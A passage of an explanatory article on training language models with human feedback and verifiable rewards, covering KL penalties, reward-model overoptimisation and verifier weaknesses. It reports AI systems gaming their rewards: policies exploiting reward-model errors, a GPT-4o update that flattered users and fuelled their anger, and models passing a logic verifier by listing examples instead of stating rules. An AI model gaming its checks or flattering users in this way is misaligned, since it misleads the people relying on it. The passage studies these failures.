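However, this experiment simulated its human labels with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same model judged the final policies. It drew its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning algorithms also assume but real people may not follow. Besides their labels, the designs differ in how they sample answers. The offline design updates the policy with two randomly sampled answers per prompt, while the online designs sample 16 and use those with the highest and lowest scores. The tenfold saving therefore reflects all these differences combined, and doesn't show how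 much comes from labelling fresh answers.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. They extrapolated this from two-parameter curves fitted to each method's results, and a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as any of their runs collected.

Updating the reward model and the policy continuously can also make training unstable. With earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while, and then its win rate fell sharply. In those methods, the signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the fall. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the fall and produced a worse policy than adding the constant did. The researchers do not identify the cause of the fall.

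### When retraining reinforces errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe one way a retraining loop could fail, which they call alignment collapse. The policy finds answers that the reward model scores too highly and produces more of them. Those answers then dominate the reward model's next training set, and retraining can strengthen the error instead of removing it.

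Retraining the reward model can make things worse, even though fresh labels should correct overrated answers. In the researchers' small experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. The length-only reward model, for example, has a single coefficient, which can't represent a preference for 200 words. The policy therefore doesn't settle at that length. When it reaches 300 words, new labels turn the coefficient negative. The policy then shortens its answers until they are far too short, and the next round of labels turns the coefficient positive again. This is a cycle rather than a collapse, but both happen because the reward model can fit the latest answers only by getting others wrong.

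Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Ordinary training considers how a change in the policy would affect its reward under the current reward model. It ignores how the new answers would change the next reward model. Taking both into account is equivalent to training on an effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + s(x,y)$$

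The steering term $s$ estimates how much the average score of the policy's answers would rise if this answer had more weight in the reward model's training data. Computing it exactly is impractical for large networks, so the researchers' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. When the reward model learns from direct ratings, the simplified term is

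$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the answer's true value and the squared gradient measures how easily training moves its score. Suppose the reward model gives an answer 8, its true value is 5 and the squared gradient is 2. The term is then −6. With a coefficient of 0.1, it lowers the answer's reward from 8 to 7.4, so the policy has less reason to exploit an error that retraining would probably correct.

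The simplification also removes a possible problem with the full term, which favours any answer that would make the next reward model score the policy higher, even when the higher score is unjustified. The simplified version always penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones.

True values are unknown in practice, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably overrated that answer.

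The researchers first tested the idea in a ten-dimensional space with a single best point. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent examples. Under standard retraining, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true values, the policy reached the point and stayed there.

The language-model test used a policy with 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers, and the algorithm trained it on the one with the highest score. Training updated only the reward model's final layer, and a frozen language model supplied the preference labels. Another language model compared the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Against standard retraining, the version that used the labeller's true preferences won 440 times, lost 256 and tied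 121. The version that estimated the error won 242 times, lost 201 and tied 374.

The first version had information that standard retraining lacked when choosing answers, so part of its advantage may not come from foresight. The second version is a fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. It won 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. These comparisons show which policy did better, but not that the standard one collapsed. The researchers call the language-model test a proof of concept.

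The results from Google DeepMind and from Gauthier and colleagues are therefore compatible. Google DeepMind's whole 9-billion-parameter reward model could learn from new labels, and those labels covered a wide range of prompts. Gauthier and colleagues restricted their reward model so tightly that it may have been unable to correct its mistakes. Neither study used human labels, and neither varied the reward model's capacity in a full-size language-model run.

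A reward model can also be retrained without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that predicts the reward model's average score for each prompt. During training, the method treats the policy's answers as good if they score well above this prediction and bad if they score well below it. It ignores the rest and trains the reward model to score the two groups further apart. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks with outside labels rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, up from 30.2%. These gains are modest, and because the reward model supplies its own labels, the method may still entrench errors that the benchmarks fail to detect.

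### What a fixed verifier changes

A program that checks whether the boxed answer is 77 is not trained on any answers. It gives the same text the same reward throughout training, and it works equally well with a policy built on Llama or Qwen. Nobody retrains it, so the policy cannot influence a later version of it. It therefore avoids the kind of staleness that affects reward models, the mismatch between base models, and the retraining loop.

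A rule-based verifier's error rate can change even though its code stays the same, because the policy's answers change. Huang and colleagues found, for example, that answer-matching verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, so a fixed verifier can become less accurate in this respect as the policy improves.

Test suites for code have a similar limitation. A few simple tests may be enough early in training, when many of the policy's programs fail on ordinary inputs. Later, most remaining errors may involve inputs the tests don't cover. The developer then has to add tests, much as a developer using RLHF has to label new answers.

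A useful set of problems also gradually becomes too easy as the policy improves. Developers can replace solved problems with harder ones, but the new problems need reference answers or tests too.

Partial credit is another option for problems that are still too hard. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained their policy on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed at first. Training on the answer key alone brought its accuracy on MATH-500 to 75.3%. In another run, their judge also gave failed solutions credit for how far they got before the first error, and accuracy reached 75.7%. The difference is within the test's noise, which they put at one to two points. The judge also brings back a neural scorer whose accuracy depends on what the policy writes. On these hard problems, it gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

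## How drift from the reference model is measured and limited

A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those in its training data. The KL penalty limits this movement by subtracting $\beta$ from the reward for every nat of drift from the reference model. For any reward and any $\beta$, a short formula gives the policy that best balances reward against drift. Pass/fail rewards and reward-model scores can lead to very different amounts of drift under this formula.

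### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and suppose that training could set the probability of every answer directly. The aim is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

with probabilities that add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for enforcing such a constraint:

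1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero, so $r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$.
2. Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where the constant $c$ is the same for every answer.
3. Exponentiating, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

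The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If two answers start at 50% each, one earns 1 point more than the other and $\beta$ is 0.455, the better answer becomes nine times as likely as the other. Their probabilities are then 90% and 10%, a drift of 0.37 nats.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it scales the formula's numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. Solving the formula for $r$ gives DPO's implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

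Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Why pass/fail rewards need only limited drift

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.25, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of the correct answers by e² = 7.39, from 0.25 to 1.85, and leaves the weight of the wrong ones at 0.75. The best policy answers correctly with probability 1.85/(1.85 + 0.75) = 0.71. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.71 × ln(0.71/0.25) + 0.29 × ln(0.29/0.75) = 0.47 nats.

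If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.25, a policy that is always right must drift by at least ln(1/0.25) = 1.39 nats. It reaches this minimum by dropping the wrong answers and making every correct answer four times as likely. A policy could also earn the full reward by always giving one particular correct answer, but if the reference model gave that answer with probability 0.001, the drift would be ln(1/0.001) = 6.9 nats.

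Once a policy is always right, a pass/fail reward gives it no reason to drift further. A reward model's score can keep rising among acceptable answers, so further drift can keep paying. As an illustration, suppose that a reward model's scores for the reference model's answers follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation as the pass/fail reward, $\sigma$ = 0.433. The optimum then has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, which has no upper limit:

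| $\beta$ | Correct answers at the pass/fail optimum | Drift with the pass/fail reward, in nats | Drift with the reward-model score, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 1.27 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 1.38 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 1.39 | 37.5 |

With a strong penalty, the pass/fail reward causes slightly more drift than the reward model does, but with a weak penalty the reward model causes more. Real reward-model scores have a maximum, which limits drift to the negative log of the reference model's probability for the top-scoring answer. For an answer of several hundred tokens, that limit could be hundreds of nats.

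Because all correct answers earn the same reward, the pass/fail optimum keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct solution a hundred times as often as another, so does the optimum, whatever $\beta$ is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that such an optimum often concentrates on a single type of answer. They propose raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. This produces more varied answers but requires more drift than the minimum needed for the same pass rate.

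GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not divide the penalty, so the same $\beta$ has a different effective strength in GRPO than in PPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, the division has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy is right. In the example above, with $\beta$ still at 0.5, Mroueh's formula gives 97% correct after one full round of optimisation and more than 99.99% after two, whereas the undivided reward would stop at 71%.

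### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Developers use rollouts to estimate the KL divergence because a model can write too many different answers to sum the log-ratio over all of them. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes the usual method, which is to run each rollout through both models, subtract the reference model's log-probability for each token from the policy's, and add up the differences. The average over many rollouts approximates the KL divergence, but a single rollout's estimate is noisy and can be negative.

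John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO, described two alternatives in a 2020 blog post. Let $u$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The table applies all three estimators to a choice between two tokens, where the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. It shows the average estimate, with the standard deviation of a single sample in brackets.

| Estimator | Formula | Policy at 60% and 40% (true KL 0.020) | Policy at 90% and 10% (true KL 0.37) |
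|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log u$ | 0.020 (0.199) | 0.37 (0.66) |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$ | 0.020 (0.004) | 0.29 (0.34) |
| k3 | $u - 1 - \log u$ | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.37 (0.67) |

The k1 and k3 estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. k3 adds $u - 1$ to k1, a term that averages zero over the policy's own samples. When the two models are close, this term cancels most of the noise in k1, but in the 90% case k3 is no less noisy than k1. The k2 estimator is less noisy than k1 in both cases, but it is biased, and the bias grows with the drift. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath used k3.

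Applying the penalty requires the gradient of the KL divergence, and differentiating an unbiased estimate of the KL does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer, but differentiating the estimate on a fixed set of rollouts captures only the change in the log-ratios.

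The placement of the estimate therefore matters. PPO implementations traditionally subtract it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, which the software differentiates, as Lambert describes. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried k1 and k3 in both places. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a verifier, using $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

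| Estimator and placement | Effect of the penalty's average gradient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reduces the intended KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None, because it averages zero | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | Reduces a KL in the opposite direction, token by token | Stable |

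Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. With k3 in the loss, the penalty roughly measures $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. This penalty is large when the policy almost stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives. Tang and Munos give the optimum for this reversed penalty when it applies to whole answers. In the pass/fail example with $\beta$ = 0.05, the policy at that optimum is correct 96% of the time, while the intended penalty allows nearly 100%.

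At $\beta$ = 0.05, models trained with k1 in the reward scored higher than those trained with k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions, which it hadn't trained on. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the unbiased gradient that k1 gives in the reward. But a lower $\beta$ also raised scores in these experiments, and the two penalties may differ in strength at the same $\beta$, so part of the gain could come from a weaker penalty.

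DeepSeek changed its estimator for a related reason. If a sampled token is 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the gradient of k3 pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 999. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. In the gradient of this product, the large term cancels, leaving a weight of about ln 1,000 = 6.9, scaled by that ratio. DeepSeek also varies the penalty by subject and uses a weak one or none for mathematics.

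### Fixed penalties and KL targets

With a fixed $\beta$, a developer sets the price of drift and finds out during the run how much drift results. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each update:

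$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

Here $e$ is the relative error, $\mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}} - 1$, which the controller limits to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the relative error of 0.5 is reduced to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, $\beta$ doubles after 35 updates. If the KL falls to 9, $\beta$ shrinks by 1% per update. In the experiments, the target was 10 nats for a model that continued stories in a positive tone and 6 nats for one that wrote vivid descriptions.

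A controller also compensates for the arbitrary scale of a reward model. If every score were ten times larger, $\beta$ would settle about ten times higher. But a target works poorly with pass/fail rewards. In the example above, full reward requires only 1.39 nats, so a controller with a target of 6 nats would keep lowering $\beta$ and remove the penalty on drift that doesn't increase reward. According to Lambert, developers now mostly use a small fixed $\beta$ or, in many verifier recipes, none.

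A fixed $\beta$ limits drift only if the reference model also stays fixed. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, and each full round of optimisation then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that $m$ such rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/m$. This may help explain why updating the reference model accounted for so much of the improvement in the three-stage runs by Ackermann and colleagues. If each stage had reached its optimum on the same reward, the penalty would have been a third as strong.

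### Why real training can drift further

In the pass/fail example, 1.39 nats is the minimum drift a policy needs to always be right. The ideal optimum reaches this minimum, but a real training run can drift much further for the same reward.

One cause of drift is noise in the gradient estimates. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each complete answer. Natural gradients take into account how each step changes the probabilities. When they are exact and the learning rate is small enough, a policy that starts at the reference model moves steadily to the optimum without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers. Gradients estimated from samples add random movement in other directions. In a neural network, all answers also share the same weights,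 so an update that raises one answer's probability changes others too.

Ordinary policy gradients can also push the policy systematically toward one answer. They most strongly reinforce the correct answer that the policy samples most often, and that answer can crowd out the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting it.

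A small KL penalty does little to limit drift. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is exactly $\beta$, the penalty coefficient, times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If $\beta$ is small, a policy can be far from the optimum and still score almost as well. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earned 10 points and $\beta$ was 0.05. Collapsing onto a single correct answer that had probability 0.001 under the reference model would add 5.5 nats of unnecessary divergence from that model but lower the objective by only 0.28 points.

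Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO fell short of the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They used a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward, the score from a program that rates how positive a text is. To estimate the optimum, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million rollouts, PPO's reward was clearly below the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

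### Best-of-N as a yardstick

A figure such as 6 nats is hard to picture. Developers often compare it with best-of-N sampling, in which the reference model writes $N$ answers and the scorer keeps the best one. This involves no training, but it produces a new distribution over answers, whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N$ = 16, that is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The formula comes from ranking the reference model's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of $N$ falls at position $v$ with density $N v^{N-1}$. The formula is the average logarithm of that density. By the same formula, 6 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 answers, and 10 nats to the best of about 60,000.

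*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact if every answer has a different score and the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the $N$ samples. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for $N$ = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

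The formula can greatly overestimate the KL of best-of-$N$ sampling when answers repeat or scores tie. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong. The true KL can't exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as $N$ increases. Pass/fail rewards produce ties even when the answers are long and all different. If the reference model is right 25% of the time and ties are broken at random, the best of 16 is right 99% of the time at a KL of 1.32 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

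### Changes that KL does not reveal

Developers usually measure KL on the training prompts, so it is weak evidence of how the policy has changed on others. InstructGPT's training included a KL penalty, but the policy still got worse at some public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing ordinary next-word training on pretraining text into the updates. KL is also averaged over prompts, so a value of 1 nat could mean 1 nat on every prompt, or 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest.

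KL also measures the size of a change but not whether it is an improvement. If the reference model is right half the time, a policy that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time have both drifted from it by 0.37 nats. Developers therefore have to measure separately how true quality changes with KL.

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers with fixed penalties for drifting from the reference model, but the policies still learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, probably because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy.

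A policy can exploit a reward model's errors even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to a nonsense answer that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts. A policy that writes this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model gains about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not solve this problem when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

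## What happens when the policy exploits errors in its reward

To find out whether a policy's answers improve as it drifts, researchers compare the score it trains on with a more trusted score that isn't used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy is probably earning reward from errors in the training score. Researchers have made this comparison for reward models, test suites and written grading rubrics.

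### Gold reward rises, peaks and falls

Tracking true quality through dozens of training runs would take too many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" reward model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on up to 90,000 of those pairs, and kept the rest for testing. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each smaller reward model, usually without a KL penalty, and scored the policy's answers with the gold reward model during training.

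The small reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. This formula fitted the gold reward well, except very close to the start:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations. $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ are fitted constants, and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL penalty's $\beta$. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1$. The gain falls back to zero when $d$ reaches $e$ times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times larger.

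For example, if $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 standard deviations after 20 nats of drift and returns to zero at 148 nats. If $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ were 0.18, the gain would peak at 1.07 standard deviations after 35 nats. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$. By this formula, even a small reduction in $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ lets the policy drift much further before quality declines.

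Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also trained with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the small reward model's score but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same gold-reward curve, much as ending the run sooner would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on PPO's settings. A penalty can still help, because stopping near the peak of the curve is better than going past it, but the developer needs some other measure of quality to find the peak.

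Independent, normally distributed noise in the small reward model's scores can't explain the fall in gold reward. If each score were the gold reward plus such noise, answers with higher scores would still have higher gold rewards on average, though by less than the scores suggest. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of gold reward on average. The errors must therefore take another form. For example, the length-only reward model described earlier gives scores that are roughly right for the answers it trained on and increasingly wrong beyond them.

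### Why ten times more labels help only a little

More labels make the reward model more accurate, so the policy should be able to drift further before its answers get worse. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats.

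Their argument treats the gold reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits then apply:

1. A policy that may drift by $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is about what one would gain by picking the best of $e^K$ random answers.
2. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in this model the labels carry no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt, the policy can do no better than to pick the best of about $2pM$ known answers.

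Together these give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The researchers also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons lets a policy come within a constant factor of this limit. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels should add only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Developers need to know $p$ to calculate the budget itself from the formula.

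Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ about 12%, from 3.03 to 3.39. At the illustrative $2.50 per comparison used earlier, the additional 90,000 comparisons would cost $225,000.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes. For each of 128 new prompts, each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers (about 8 nats). They recorded the highest gold reward each model reached at any number of candidates.

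With the smallest type of reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The results held when the researchers reweighted the sampled answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives the ideal result of KL-penalised training, instead of picking the best one. They also held, with a slightly looser fit, when the gold reward model gave noisy labels.

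A line in $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of labels, explained 99.0% of the variation, so the test could not distinguish it from a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest reward models. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted those models slightly better. For the larger reward models, trained on noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better. The choice matters in practice because going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raises $\log M$ by 25% but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12%. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the measured gain need not rise by exactly these percentages.

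Other limits come from the design. A reward model supplied all the labels, and the researchers didn't train any policies. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-$N$ sampling for the same improvement, so a budget in nats may not carry over between the two. The dataset also grew by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the curve combines the effects of more labels and more varied prompts. The experiment gives good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

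### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

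OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Part of the problem was that the user trial measured thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and one of the new rewards was also based on thumbs ratings. A flaw in users' ratings could therefore raise both the reward and the trial's result.

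This case is less clear than the gold-reward experiments. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no curves of reward against quality. The policy may also have accurately learned what users' ratings favoured. If so, the fault lay in treating approval as the goal, and a more accurate model of those ratings would not have helped.

### A test suite that accepts wrong programs

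A fixed program avoids some of these problems, but a policy can still earn reward from the program's mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views of what happens when a verifier accepts wrong answers. One is that training is robust to these errors, and any reward hacking comes from behaviors the model already had. The other is that reinforcement learning makes the hacking more common.

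Zhang tested this on MBPP, the set of Python problems whose original tests often accept wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis and the criterion for a meaningful difference before the results came in. In each run, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps on 250 problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and five otherwise identical runs used a separate suite of about 105 tests per problem.

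The runs with the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward. On 292 held-out problems scored with the larger suites, the other runs were ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper 95% confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable gap. Two other small models also stayed within Zhang's limit.

The policy did not seem to learn new ways to exploit the tests. About 15% of the programs that earned the reward failed the larger suite. This share hardly changed during training, and it did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang examined 11 problems where wrong programs often earned the reward. On nine of them, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after.

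Training rewarded some incorrect code. An audit of all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite found that 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the larger suite or disputes over what the task required. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger suite, so GRPO gave all its positive advantages to those programs.

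A developer can find most of these problems before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. On problems with at least one such program, 46% of the programs that later earned the reward failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other problems.

The result offers only limited reassurance about this test suite. Training improved the held-out score by only about two points, so a gap of 0.75 points would be over a third of the gain. Larger models that train for longer also have more chances to find a test suite's weaknesses. In an exploratory analysis, the runs with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower on held-out problems of the type whose tests let wrong programs through, but this did not replicate cleanly in the other two models.

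### A check that covers only part of the task

MBPP's tests check the right property, whether a program works, but on too few inputs. A verifier can also run its check correctly and still accept answers that don't do the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, in which the labelled examples are trains going east or west. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of giving a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

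The researchers caught these shortcuts by testing the same response on a copy of the task with every train and car renamed. The renaming breaks a list of the old names but doesn't affect a rule about red cars.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. One was rewarded on the original tasks and the other on the renamed copies. In the first run, the scores on both versions rose together until about step 250. The score on the original tasks then kept rising while the score on the renamed copies levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout.

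This is direct evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a verifier that has no neural network and makes no random errors. The true score stopped improving but did not fall, whereas the gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Each condition had only one run.

Helff and colleagues also counted shortcuts in models that developers had already released. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks:

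| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 13 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0 |
| Eight models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR | 0 each |

The researchers conclude that only RLVR-trained models take these shortcuts. The table supports a weaker claim, because two Olmo models trained with RLVR took none and nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to assume which ones were trained with RLVR.

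The two larger Olmo models offer a better comparison. According to the LessWrong post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, they had the same training data and differed only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. The increase from 0 to 13 shortcuts therefore suggests that longer training can produce them, though 13 in 1,000 is still rare.

Checks on whether an answer follows instructions have the same kind of gap. The five "try harder" lines, for example, would pass as career ideas. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier work added a reward model or a language model to check whether the answer did what the user wanted.

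### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

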